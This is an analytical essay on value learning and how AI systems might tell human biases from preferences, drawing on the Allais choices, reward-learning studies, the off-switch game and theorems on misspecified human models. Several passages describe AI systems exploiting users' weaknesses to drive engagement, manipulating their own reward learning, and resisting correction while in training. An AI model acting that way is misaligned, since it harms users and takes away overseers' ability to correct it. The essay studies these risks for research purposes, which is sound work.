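Infante and colleagues criticise a broader programme, which they call preference purification. Its best-known supporters, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, want policies that make people better off by their own standards. They count a decision as bad if the person would have decided otherwise with full attention, complete information, unlimited ability to reason and complete self-control. Purifying someone's preferences means working out what she would have chosen under those conditions.

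To test this, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They then ask whether SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but none of his limitations, would choose the same food wherever it was placed.

SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. These facts determine which he should choose only if there is a correct way to weigh his health against his enjoyment, and Infante and colleagues know of no argument in economics or decision theory that there must be one. If there isn't, he can take the food at the front because he feels drawn to it, as Joe does, without making an error in reasoning. If we insisted that a rational person must have a fixed ranking, SuperReasoner would have to invent one, and we could not learn anything about Joe from it.

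According to Infante and colleagues, purification therefore assumes that each of us contains an inner rational agent with complete and stable preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that makes the mistakes. Psychologists have described the shell in detail, but nobody has explained how the inner agent forms its preferences. The same criticism applies to some value learners, since a model that pairs one fixed reward function with a biased planner has the same structure.

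The argument shows that a perfect reasoner might have no ranking of cake and fruit, but not that such gaps are common. SuperReasoner would refuse a cake containing something he was allergic to, wherever it stood. Purified preferences could still be useful even if they had some gaps. The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends purification by arguing that preferences are more like judgements than feelings, so reasoning can correct them. Infante and colleagues reply that Hausman also accepts that sound reasoning may leave some pairs of options unranked.

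### The Allais choices

The most famous test of whether an inconsistency is a mistake comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In May 1952, over lunch at a conference in Paris, Allais asked the statistician Leonard Savage to choose between Gambles 1 and 2, and then between Gambles 3 and 4. Savage later described them as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
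| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Many people take Gamble 1, since it makes them rich for certain, and then Gamble 4, since a 10% chance of the larger prize seems better than an 11% chance of the smaller one. Savage did too. But expected utility theory, which Savage was at the conference to defend, rules out this combination. In this theory, a person gives each prize a utility u and prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. If we set the utility of nothing at zero, preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that

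u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2,500,000) + 0.89 × u($500,000)

Subtracting 0.89 × u($500,000) from both sides leaves 0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2,500,000). Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 implies the reverse inequality.

Savage noticed that the two gambles in each pair pay the same on tickets 12–100, and decided to ignore those tickets. Each choice was then between a certain $500,000 and a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. Savage preferred the certain money, changed from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and said that this had "corrected an error".

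Consistency did not require that change, because switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 would also have removed the conflict. Infante and colleagues point out that Savage decided by consulting a feeling about a third choice, and that someone who reflected in a different order could have reached a different preference. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, accept that Savage's reasoning was coherent, but they distinguish an error by a person's own standards from a breach of an axiom. If someone takes x over y, y over z and z over x, they have breached an axiom, but an adviser can't tell from the breach which of the three choices to correct.

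Infante and colleagues also consider a method that would correct such choices automatically. A doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey about risky treatments. The doctor fits a formula in which people treat the step from 99% to 100% as larger than the step from 10% to 11%, and then removes this distortion. But people who face Allais's gambles are told the probabilities and could repeat them correctly if asked. They choose as if they had the odds wrong, but that doesn't mean they do. Infante and colleagues don't object to the doctor tidying the data to fit a model she needs to use, only to the claim that the patient had the tidied preferences all along.

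In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked 29 people to make choices of this kind, showed them an argument against what they had chosen, and let them choose again. Breaking Savage's rule remained the most common response. The choices were hypothetical and the group was small, but economists have since repeated the experiment with 147 people and real payments. After reading the case for the other choice, 31 of the 87 people who had followed the rule switched to Allais's pattern, and 32 of the 60 who had broken the rule switched to following it. The share who broke it was 41% both before and after.

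### What a reward learner records

In AI research, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) raise the same doubt in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They object that most alignment methods give each person a single, fixed reward function. In their model, the score a person gives an event depends on her cognitive state, which includes her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences. A learner that fits a reward function to her ratings therefore learns how someone in that state evaluates things. If she was misinformed or in a bad mood, her scores reflect that as well as her tastes, and the learner can't separate these influences using the scores alone.

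One of their examples concerns Bob, whom an AI system can either leave alone or expose to conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob scores each exposure at −100. Exposure turns him into a believer, and then he scores it at +100. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them loses 100 on the first exposure and gains 100 on each later one, so over more than two steps it does best by converting him. No policy is best by the standards of both natural Bob and the believer, because natural Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he becomes a believer, and the believer wants it always to do so, even if he stops believing.

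Most of us would side with natural Bob and call the believer's view a distortion. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the same scores could describe influence that looks desirable, such as a system playing Bob opera, which he hates at first and then grows to love. Our verdict must therefore come from what we think of opera and conspiracy theories. The researchers compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's states should count, and find that each either allows influence people may not want or is so cautious that the system often does nothing.

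In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether preferences are the right target at all. According to Li's *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (2026), they call methods such as RLHF "preferentist". These methods treat preferences as instances of people's values, on the assumption that a system that satisfies the preferences will also serve the values. Preferences can be fleeting or superficial, and they leave out the reasons behind them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that some values may have no common scale, which is the difficulty SuperReasoner had with the cake and the fruit.

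They would instead build systems more like tools for a particular purpose, each following standards that suit its role and the people affected have agreed on. Published behaviour guidelines for AI models already do something like this. The designers of a shopping assistant could then ask how a good shopping assistant treats a customer who orders crisps and has said she would rather not, instead of asking what she really wants. This question is easier to discuss in public. But the problem remains, because the people who agree on the standards have their own biases and still have to decide when an assistant should question an order.

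### Errors by the person's own standards

We can easily identify some mistakes without assuming an inner rational agent. A man who buys decaffeinated coffee because he misread the label has made an error by his own standards, and will say so when someone shows him the packet. Infante and colleagues accept cases like this. Energy companies sell identical electricity at different prices, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest tariff when the tariffs are complicated. We can reasonably call this a mistake, because anyone would rather pay less for the same electricity, and we can check which tariff is cheapest without looking into the customer's mind. There is no similar check for whether a mug is worth $5 to someone.

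Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable*, distinguish three ways a decision can go wrong: the person misunderstands her options or their consequences, fails to find the best option by her own criteria, or applies the wrong criteria. Researchers can show misunderstanding fairly directly by asking her questions about the options. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that any evidence could prove that someone who understood her options and their consequences, and chose well by her own criteria, should have had different criteria.

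Researchers tested three ways of detecting flawed choices, in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They asked whether people understood the task, asked how confident people were in their choices, and checked whether the same pattern appeared in a similar task without risk, where it is plainly an error. The methods gave conflicting results for people who avoid small gambles that would pay off on average. Questions about understanding did not show that misunderstanding explained this caution. The comparison with riskless tasks classed the caution as flawed, while low confidence suggested that the flaw was a lack of caution.

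Bernheim and colleagues found serious problems with the confidence and comparison methods. For example, many people who reported low confidence only meant that the gamble might not pay off. The questions about understanding were more reliable, but they missed a substantial share of the errors in riskless tasks, where the right answer was known. So a value learner that corrected only proven misunderstandings would seldom overrule a real preference, but it would leave some mistakes uncorrected.

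### What people endorse on reflection

When nobody has misunderstood anything, the person herself might decide whether her choice was a mistake. Dietrich and colleagues discuss a definition by the economist Itzhak Gilboa, under which behaviour is rational for someone if she doesn't wish to change it after seeing an analysis of it. The judgement is hers instead of an observer's, so whether buying the crisps was a mistake depends on whether she stands by it after thinking it over.

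Experiments on this idea have produced conflicting results. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, had them choose between lotteries, and showed them any conflicts. Many people wanted to follow the axioms and revised their choices to fit. But the experiment mixed the standard axioms with implausible ones, which may have made the standard ones look better, and it offered revisions only to people who had endorsed an axiom and then broken it. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) left out the implausible axioms and let everyone revise. Among the violations they could clearly interpret, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

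The exception was dominance, where intentional violations did not significantly outnumber mistakes. Dominance is the rule that a person should not take a gamble if another offers at least as good a chance of reaching every possible amount, and a better chance of reaching some. Even so, some people may have a reason to break it. In one of the choices, both gambles offer a 20% chance of €30, but the better one offers a 42% chance of €9 and the worse one only 38%. In one in five of the possible draws, the better gamble pays nothing while the worse one pays €30. Someone who hates regret might choose the worse gamble to avoid that outcome, and might still want it after hearing the rule explained.

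The outcome of reflection also depends on which arguments people consider. In the repetition of Slovic and Tversky's experiment, 65 of the 147 people switched between following Savage's rule and breaking it after reading an argument for only one side. If someone's considered view depends on which argument she reads, or which she reads last, it varies with irrelevant circumstances, as the price of the chocolates did. The other 82 people did not switch, so reflection may give many people a stable answer. The evidence for this would be more convincing if they had heard both sides in both orders.

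Another difficulty is that people can disagree with themselves about which of their preferences should count. Philosophers call a preference about one's own preferences a second-order preference. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one.

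A second-order preference may not settle the matter, because a person can have two that conflict. At breakfast, the woman with the crisps might wish she didn't want them, and on a relaxed evening she might wish she would stop fretting about such small pleasures. The breakfast wish may be wise, or she may have absorbed it from years of diet advertising. Asking which wish she would like to have could produce the same disagreement at the next level.

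A cautious designer could apply Bernheim and Rangel's rule to people's verdicts instead of their choices. The system would treat a behaviour as a bias only if the person would disown it no matter when someone asked her or in what order she heard the arguments. This protects people from a verdict that depends on timing, but it leaves many cases undecided.

### Which biases remain clear

Misreading the coffee label, choosing the more expensive tariff for identical electricity, and walking to a noodle shop without knowing that it is closed all pass this test. So does giving the popular answer to the Linda problem, at least for people who have understood the explanation. In each case, others can check the evidence of what went wrong, and the person would normally agree as soon as she saw it. Calling these cases biases still requires an assumption, such as that customers want cheap electricity,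 but none of the views in this debate gives a reason to reject it. The sceptics' argument therefore doesn't eliminate the distinction between bias and preference.

Almost nobody would defend the digits' influence in the chocolate sale, so a learner can safely treat it as a bias, but there may be no true price to recover after removing it. Choosing a dominated gamble is usually a mistake, unless the person understands the rule and would rather avoid regret. People who know all the facts can still disagree about whether the valuations of the mug, the Allais choices and the price offered to a rude seller reflect bias or preference.

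The woman's purchase of crisps is one of the disputed cases. If she condemns it at breakfast and defends it at nine in the evening, knowing the same facts both times, an assistant that keeps watching her will record more instances of each verdict but won't learn which one to act on.

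## The view that systems should learn values directly and stay open to correction

An assistant could help the woman without knowing whether to believe what she says at breakfast or what she says at nine in the evening. It could ask her what to do about the crisps, act on her answer, and change course if she objects. Some researchers want to build AI systems that work this way, so that safety doesn't depend on separating every bias from every preference.

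Part of their case is that knowledge of people's biases is dangerous. A system that learns the woman's biases and deduces her preferences from them will at some point be able to get her to the crisps shelf before it has learned whether she wants to be there. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that a system should instead learn preferences that someone has labelled as preferences. A system that has learned only her values has to offer her something she values to influence her, whereas one that has learned only her weaknesses can influence her only by exploiting them.

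### A recommender that knows people's weaknesses

Gorman and Armstrong illustrate this with a simulated video recommender. Each day it picks one of 1,000 new videos for a user, and it scores a point if she watches to the end. Five numbers between 0 and 1 describe features she might value, such as genre and storyline. Five more describe features that exploit irrationality, such as cliff-hangers. Each user has ten matching numbers for her tastes and her susceptibility to these tricks. The chance that she finishes a video is

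P(finish) = exp(−T² − S²)

where T is the distance between her tastes and the video's content, and S is the distance between her susceptibilities and its tricks. A well-aimed trick therefore keeps her watching as effectively as content she likes, but only the content is worth anything to her. A video's value to her is 10 − 100T², and zero stands for whatever else she would have done with the time. She gains from watching only if T² is below 0.1.

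Gorman and Armstrong averaged the results over 150 users. They designed four of the five recommenders to get users to finish videos. The fifth, which they call "aligned", picked the videos that best matched the user's tastes.

| Aim | What it knows at the start | Videos finished | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished videos | Nothing about the user | Under 40% at first, then rising | Negative, moving towards −2.4 |
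| Finished videos | Her tastes | More than with no knowledge | Least bad at first, then falling towards −2.4 |
| Finished videos | Her susceptibilities | The same as with her tastes | Worst at first, then rising towards −2.4 |
| Finished videos | Both | About 77% | About −2.4 |
| Her tastes | Her tastes | About 46% | About +3 |

These values depend heavily on the model's assumptions. A 77% chance of finishing means that T² and S² add up to roughly 0.26. Because the formula treats tastes and tricks alike, about half of that is T², which puts the typical video just past the break-even point of 0.1. If the user's alternatives were duller, and the 10 in the value formula became 20, even the recommender whose videos she finishes most often would leave her better off, though by less than the aligned one. The value is therefore negative because of an assumption about what else she could be doing.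 However, the model also treats being tricked as harmless in itself, and Gorman and Armstrong think it often isn't. Measuring the real loss requires field studies of ranking by engagement.

The gap between −2.4 and +3 is also weaker evidence for their advice than it looks, because both of those recommenders have complete information about the user's tastes and differ in their aims. A more relevant test compares the recommender that starts with information about her tastes with the one that starts with information about her susceptibilities. The first is better for her, but only until it has learned the rest from what she watches. In another version, the recommender received one of the user's ten numbers, chosen at random, each time she rejected a video, and it soon did almost as well as the one that had all the information from the start. If a system has the wrong aim, its lack of information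 about people's biases therefore protects them only briefly.

Large language models have already been trained on text about temptation and anchoring, so developers can no longer keep the general facts from them. They could still limit what a system learns about one person's weak moments. But if an assistant has no record that the woman gives in when tired, it could easily take her purchases as evidence of a taste for crisps. I think the advice is sound mainly for systems whose objective is still in doubt, which probably includes all current systems.

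### Approval of a proposed action

People's choices aren't labelled as preferences or biases, but a system could try to tell them apart by how people react to its proposals. The assistant could show the woman Saturday's shopping list without crisps and let her put them back. She will probably restore them if she likes them. If she buys them out of temptation, she will probably accept the list, because she reads it far from the shelf.

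Suppose a woman who buys crisps only because she gives in to temptation would accept the list nine times in ten. One who likes crisps would accept it three times in ten, perhaps because she finds it embarrassing to add them. A single acceptance then favours the temptation explanation by three to one. Ten acceptances would favour it by about 59,000 to one if they were independent, but they aren't, because a woman who is too embarrassed to add crisps this week will probably be too embarrassed next week. Ten acceptances may therefore be little more evidence than one. A learner that treated them as independent would make the same mistake with her approval that the Boltzmann rule makes with her purchases.

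She may also accept any list the assistant proposes. The assistant can check by sometimes including crisps. If she accepts lists with and without crisps, it has learned that she doesn't edit lists.

### Reasons for a choice

People can also explain why they chose something. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, studied how much these explanations help a simulated robot arm that has to pick up or place the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task. A learner that sees only which movement the person prefers can't tell whether size or colour matters.

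The method turns each movement into a list of numbers and uses a language model to turn the stated reason, such as "the cube is larger", into another list of the same length. It then splits each movement's list into a part that points in the same direction as the reason's list and a remainder. In the stricter of two versions, training makes the first part account for the person's choice and pushes the remainder to contribute equally to both movements.

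With the training colours, a reward model that did not use reasons identified the better picking movement 95% of the time. When Hwang and colleagues swapped the colours, its accuracy fell to 60%. A model that used reasons was 82% accurate after the swap, and 78% accurate when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason. For placing, reasons raised accuracy from 82% to 94%. The gains were less consistent in a version with four tasks, where accuracy on one task fell.

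The woman's purchases have the same ambiguity. Every evening, the crisps are tasty, the shelf is next to the till, and she is tired. If she says she bought them because she looks forward to them all day, the assistant should expect her to want them delivered too. If she says she bought them because they were next to the till, she may not miss them when she shops online. In the second case, the assistant has learned from her answer what caused the purchase, but it still has to assume that she doesn't value buying things next to tills, which hardly anyone would dispute.

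Hwang and colleagues generated the reasons by computer from the same scoring rules that determined the choices, and they acknowledge that reasons from real people may be unreliable. People often explain a habit with a reason they thought of afterwards, and the method would be vulnerable to this because it trains the reward model to attribute the choice to whatever the person said. If the woman says she was hungry when she was actually bored, the assistant may learn to offer her crisps whenever she is hungry.

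### Questions about what is still unclear

A question helps the assistant only if the two explanations predict different answers. If it asks the woman at the shelf whether she wants crisps, she will say yes whether she likes them or is giving in. It could instead ask her in the morning whether to order crisps for Thursday evening. Suppose the assistant thinks the explanations equally likely, and expects a yes 90% of the time if she likes crisps and 20% of the time if she is easily tempted. Her answer will then remove, on average, about 40% of its uncertainty, measured as entropy. The two percentages are a model of how she answers questions, and that model could be wrong.

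*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses this measure to choose questions for a robot that carries a mug of coffee. The person teaching it may carefully keep the mug away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to people. An ordinary learner could conclude that the person doesn't mind the mug being near people. This robot first sorts the features of the task into those the person taught well, those the person neglected, and those that are irrelevant. It keeps what it learned about the laptop, drops its conclusions about the distance from people, and assumes that an apple on the table doesn't matter. It then shows the person two movements to compare and can explain which feature it is unsure about.

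Starting from these corrected beliefs improved the simulated robot's results by 13% after five questions and 11% after ten, compared with a standard method of choosing questions. In an experiment with 12 people, the corrected beliefs and the explanations each helped the robot recover the right reward function, and they helped most together. But the researchers had told the participants what goal the robot should have, and had given the robot a correct list of the neglected features. The experiment therefore tested whether people can pass on a goal they already know, whereas the woman with the crisps may not know hers.

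Directing someone's attention also affects their answer. When the simulated person had neglected only one feature, questions with explanations improved the robot's results at first and then made them worse. The answers concerned only that feature, so the robot learned nothing about how to weigh it against the others. One participant wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" it. The woman might reject crisps if the assistant asks her to think about her health, but choose them if it asks her to think about a pleasant evening. Both answers could be honest, but neither would show how she weighs health against pleasure.

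### Why an unsure system gains from correction

After all these questions, the assistant may still be unsure what the woman wants, which gives it a reason to let her overrule it. Suppose it plans to leave crisps off her order. Compared with ordering them, this is 2 units better for her if she would rather go without and 2 units worse if she wants them. The assistant can place the order straight away, or show it to her first and let her put the crisps back.

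| Assistant's confidence that she would rather go without | Expected value if it just places the order | Expected value if she can put the crisps back | Gain from letting her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 99% | 1.96 | 1.98 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If she wants the crisps, she restores them, and the loss of 2 becomes 0. If she doesn't, she leaves the order alone, and the assistant loses nothing by showing it to her. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues analysed this as the "off-switch game", in which a robot decides whether to let a person switch it off. If the robot's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences and the person decides correctly, letting the person decide never worsens the expected result, and improves it when the robot is unsure whether its plan is good for them. If the person makes mistakes, the gain shrinks and can become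 a loss.

The argument fails when a system is confident for bad reasons, because the wrong model that misled it also removes its reason to listen to the person. After ten evenings of purchases, the Boltzmann learner with β = 1 put the odds that the woman likes crisps at nearly 500 million to one. By its own calculation, letting her cancel a delivery of crisps is worth about four billionths of a point, so the slightest drawback to checking with her would outweigh it. If she did cancel, the learner would treat this as a slip, and it would need ten cancellations to return to even odds.

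A system in training might resist correction. Gorman and Armstrong expect programmers to add normative assumptions step by step, refining them after checking what the system does, because a full list would be too long to write by hand. Until they finish, the system's objective is partly wrong, and a powerful system might try to stop the programmers from changing it. Gorman and Armstrong also cite earlier work showing that a system that learns its objective while already pursuing it can have an incentive to manipulate the learning. For example, if an assistant found it easier to score well with a user who loves crisps, it could save its questions for nine in the evening, when the user is likely to say they want some.

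For these reasons, a developer may want the system to follow a rule of always accepting correction, whatever it calculates. An assistant with this rule would cancel the delivery the first time the woman asked, even if it was sure she was making a mistake.

### Christiano's easier problem

In "The easy goal inference problem is still hard", Christiano considers a system that watches what people do, infers what they want, and helps them, perhaps asking questions along the way. He finds the approach promising but thinks it relies on the optimistic assumption that a person imperfectly pursues some real set of values that a system could extract.

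Christiano isolates the difficulty by assuming unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is then to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano thought this was still wide open. More data can't help, since the table already contains everything the person would do.

The table would also include the woman's answer to every question, her reaction to every shopping list, and every reason she would give, so learning from her approval, reasons and answers doesn't avoid the problem. These responses help because we are willing to assume that some are more trustworthy than others. We assume, for example, that what she says in the morning reflects her values better than what she picks up at the till. Sceptics about true preferences would question that assumption too.

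Christiano accepts that simple models of error work well enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. Grocery shopping is more like driving than like either of those tasks.

Supporters of correction can accept all of this. An assistant that can't tell whether the woman wants crisps can still be fairly sure that she wants to make the final decision about her own shopping. That preference is simpler, and she has it whether she likes crisps or gives in to them.

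However, she can only correct mistakes that she notices. If the assistant wrongly treats her taste for crisps as a weakness and stops ordering them, she will find the cupboard empty and complain. If it mistakes a weakness for a taste and keeps ordering them, she will eat the crisps and probably say nothing. Staying open to correction therefore protects her better when the assistant mistakes a preference for a bias than when it makes the opposite mistake.

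### What developers tell their models

Companies that sell AI assistants have to act before researchers settle these questions, and two have published detailed guidance on how their models should treat people's requests. OpenAI introduced a new version of its guidance in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It wants its models to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

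Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage that deals most directly with mistakes and preferences. The passage warns against a model that follows instructions only literally or aims for immediate approval, and against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which could be paternalistic or worse. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, to consequences she has overlooked, or to a chance to think more carefully. If she is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

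Under this guidance, a shopping assistant could remind the woman that she wanted to cut down on crisps, but would order them if she still asked. The new version also has a section with instructions for models to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to report any evidence that they are misaligned.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic published in January and uses to train its Claude models, gives wellbeing a more explicit role. Anthropic wants Claude to look beyond the immediate request to the goals behind it, and to give weight to the person's long-term wellbeing while respecting their right to make decisions about their own life. It doesn't want Claude to encourage people to rely on it in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection. A model that followed this could reasonably ask the woman about her tenth bag of crisps, but it shouldn't hide the crisps from her.

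When aims conflict, Anthropic generally wants Claude to put safety ahead of even its own ethical judgement. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight, and Claude may still disagree openly. Anthropic wants this because training is imperfect and could leave a model with mistaken beliefs or flawed values. This priority addresses the weakness in the argument from uncertainty, because the model is meant to accept correction even when it is confident that it is right.

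Both companies rely on what people would endorse on reflection, but an assistant can influence that, just as one-sided arguments changed many people's choices between Allais's gambles. An assistant that chooses which consideration to raise with the woman, and at what time of day, may determine what she concludes. The knowledge of her weaknesses that worried Gorman and Armstrong would be most useful to a system with the wrong objective when it is influencing her reflection.

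Neither company can avoid deciding what counts as a bias. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise its models' responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". To apply this, somebody has to distinguish an hour that a user enjoyed from one in which she couldn't stop. OpenAI acknowledges that intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs a model should make between values.

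Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. This is partly because a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, and then behave differently in a new situation.

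## How far a wrong model of the human distorts the inferred reward

An assistant that accepts correction still needs some model of the woman to draw up her shopping list. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no model of human behaviour, whether written by hand or trained on data, will realistically be free of errors, except perhaps in very narrow domains. The value of an imperfect model of bias therefore depends on how much its errors distort the inferred reward. If small errors in the model cause only small errors in the reward, every improvement in the psychology helps, but if they can cause enormous ones, even a very good list of biases may offer little protection.

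### A tiny error with a large effect

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one theorem for each possibility. They estimate the reward function's parameters by finding the values that make the observed behaviour most probable under the assumed model of the human. They define the reward error as the squared distance between these estimates and the true parameters.

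To measure how wrong the model is, they feed it a reward function and compare the actions it predicts with the actions of a person who has that reward function. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities match and grows when the person often does things that the model treats as unlikely:

divergence = Σ P(action | person) × log [P(action | person) / P(action | model)]

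There are two ways to measure how far the model diverges from the person. The strict measure takes the largest divergence over all situations and all possible reward functions, so a small value means the model is nearly right everywhere. The lenient measure uses only the person's true reward function and averages the divergence over the situations she actually encounters.

Theorem 2 is a negative result that holds even for the strict version. It applies when actions can vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model, any set of observations and any limit on the divergence, however small, there is a possible person who stays within the limit but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. Hong and colleagues state that the squared error exceeds half of the largest possible squared distance. Their construction seems to guarantee only a quarter of that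 maximum, because a learner that infers the midpoint of a range cannot be wrong by more than half the range's length, but even a quarter is a very large error.

One of their examples can be restated with crisps. The woman can pour herself any amount from none (0) to a full bowl (1), and she wants almost none. She pours just as the model predicts, except that amounts in a tiny range around a full bowl are a billion times more likely than it predicts. The range is so narrow that she would still hardly ever pour an amount inside it, so the model is almost perfect. But if the learner sees her pour only once, and the amount falls in that range, it infers that she loves crisps.

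No known human bias looks like this quirk. As Hong and colleagues point out, it has to occur at exactly the observed actions, and amounts just outside the range are very unlikely.

### When the error stays in proportion

Theorem 3 is the good news. It uses the lenient version of the divergence:

expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The number c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. If we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against a reward parameter, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least c. So once an action starts to become less likely as the parameter rises, it can't become more likely again. In Hong and colleagues' example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes even more rewarding.

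With unlimited data, the bound follows from the learner picking the reward under which its model best fits the person's behaviour. The divergence measures how imperfectly the wrong model fits that behaviour under the true reward, so it is also the most the fit can improve if the learner picks a different reward. Log-concavity makes the fit worsen by at least c/2 times the squared distance from the best-fitting reward, and this limits how far the true reward can be from the inferred one. Hong and colleagues assume log-concavity for both the person and the model, but this version of the argument needs it only for the model, which the designer chooses.

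Suppose that going without crisps is better for the woman by 2, but temptation adds 4.2 to their pull when she is in the shop. The net pull is 2.2, so under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 she buys them on 90% of evenings. Four learners see this record, and each assumes a different strength of temptation. Here c is about 0.09.

| Temptation in the learner's model | Inferred advantage of going without | Divergence | Squared error | Limit from Theorem 3 |
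|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 (correct) | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.7 | 1.5 | 0.013 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.058 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 0 (Boltzmann rule alone) | −2.2 | 1.6 | 17.6 | 36 |

A learner that slightly underestimates the temptation also slightly underestimates how much she would gain by going without. As long as it accounts for more than 2.2 of the temptation's 4.2, it still correctly infers that she would gain. This supports building rough models of known biases into the planner. The plain Boltzmann learner wrongly infers that she would lose, but its model is far from correct.

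Log-concavity can fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues give an example in a three-by-three grid, where the value of going up from the centre is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is the best move if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. If a learner sees someone go up, two separate ranges of θ explain the move, and a small error in the learner's model could shift its estimate from one range to the other. The same could happen whenever one action serves different ends. A trip to a shop that sells crisps and fruit makes sense for someone who loves either one, but perhaps not for someone who mildly likes both.

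The bound also weakens when people rarely make mistakes, because someone who nearly always picks the better option reveals very little about how much better it is. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the factor 2/c is about 19 if no two options differ in reward by more than 2, but about 300 if they can differ by as much as 5.

For particular biases, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence. If a person discounts the future at a different rate from the one the learner assumes, the divergence is at most proportional to the difference between the rates. However, the constant of proportionality can be very large. In one of their test environments, with five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, an error of 0.01 in that factor gives a bound of about 500. The unknown reward there lay between 1 and 4, so the squared error could not have exceeded 9 anyway. The formula limits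 the error in principle, but we have to look at the experiments to see whether the error is small in practice.

### Tests in simulation and with human data

The first experiments used three grids of eight by four squares. A simulated person could walk to a distant goal worth 3 or settle for a closer waypoint worth 1, while avoiding lava, and 30% of moves slipped in an unintended direction. Some simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping and headed for the goal across dangerous ground. Others were short-sighted and preferred the waypoint. The learner had to infer the value of the goal while assuming that the person had neither bias. In all three grids, small divergences between the learner's model and the simulated person led to small reward errors, and the errors grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

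The second set used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The unknown reward parameter was the pad's horizontal position, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hong and colleagues simulated pilots who misjudged their engines' thrust and pilots who had not finished learning the game. They drew ten datasets of 10,000 observations for each setting and found the same pattern.

Hong and colleagues then collected flights from ten people and trained a policy to imitate them. These players tended not to allow for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers first gave the learner a model of a near-perfect pilot, then mixed in more and more of the human policy. The reward error shrank as the model improved, as it did in Chan and colleagues' simulations, and they saw no sign of a small modelling error causing a large one in the reward.

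These tests were easier than real value learning would be. In each environment, the learner had to infer only one number and knew everything else about the reward. The model of the human pilots also improved by moving in a straight line towards the true model. Psychologists tend to correct one part of a model at a time, and if two errors had been cancelling each other out, fixing only one could make the inferred reward less accurate.

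### Good predictions from the wrong reward

Engineers normally check a model by how well it predicts new data. Steinhardt and Evans argued in 2017 that machine learning is good at making such predictions but offers much less assurance about quantities nobody observes, such as preferences.

After fitting, all four learners in the table correctly predict that the woman will buy crisps on 90% of evenings. Observing another thousand evenings in the same shop would not distinguish them. The divergences in the table do, but we needed to know her true reward to calculate them. A designer therefore cannot conclude from a model's good predictions that Theorem 3 guarantees a good reward.

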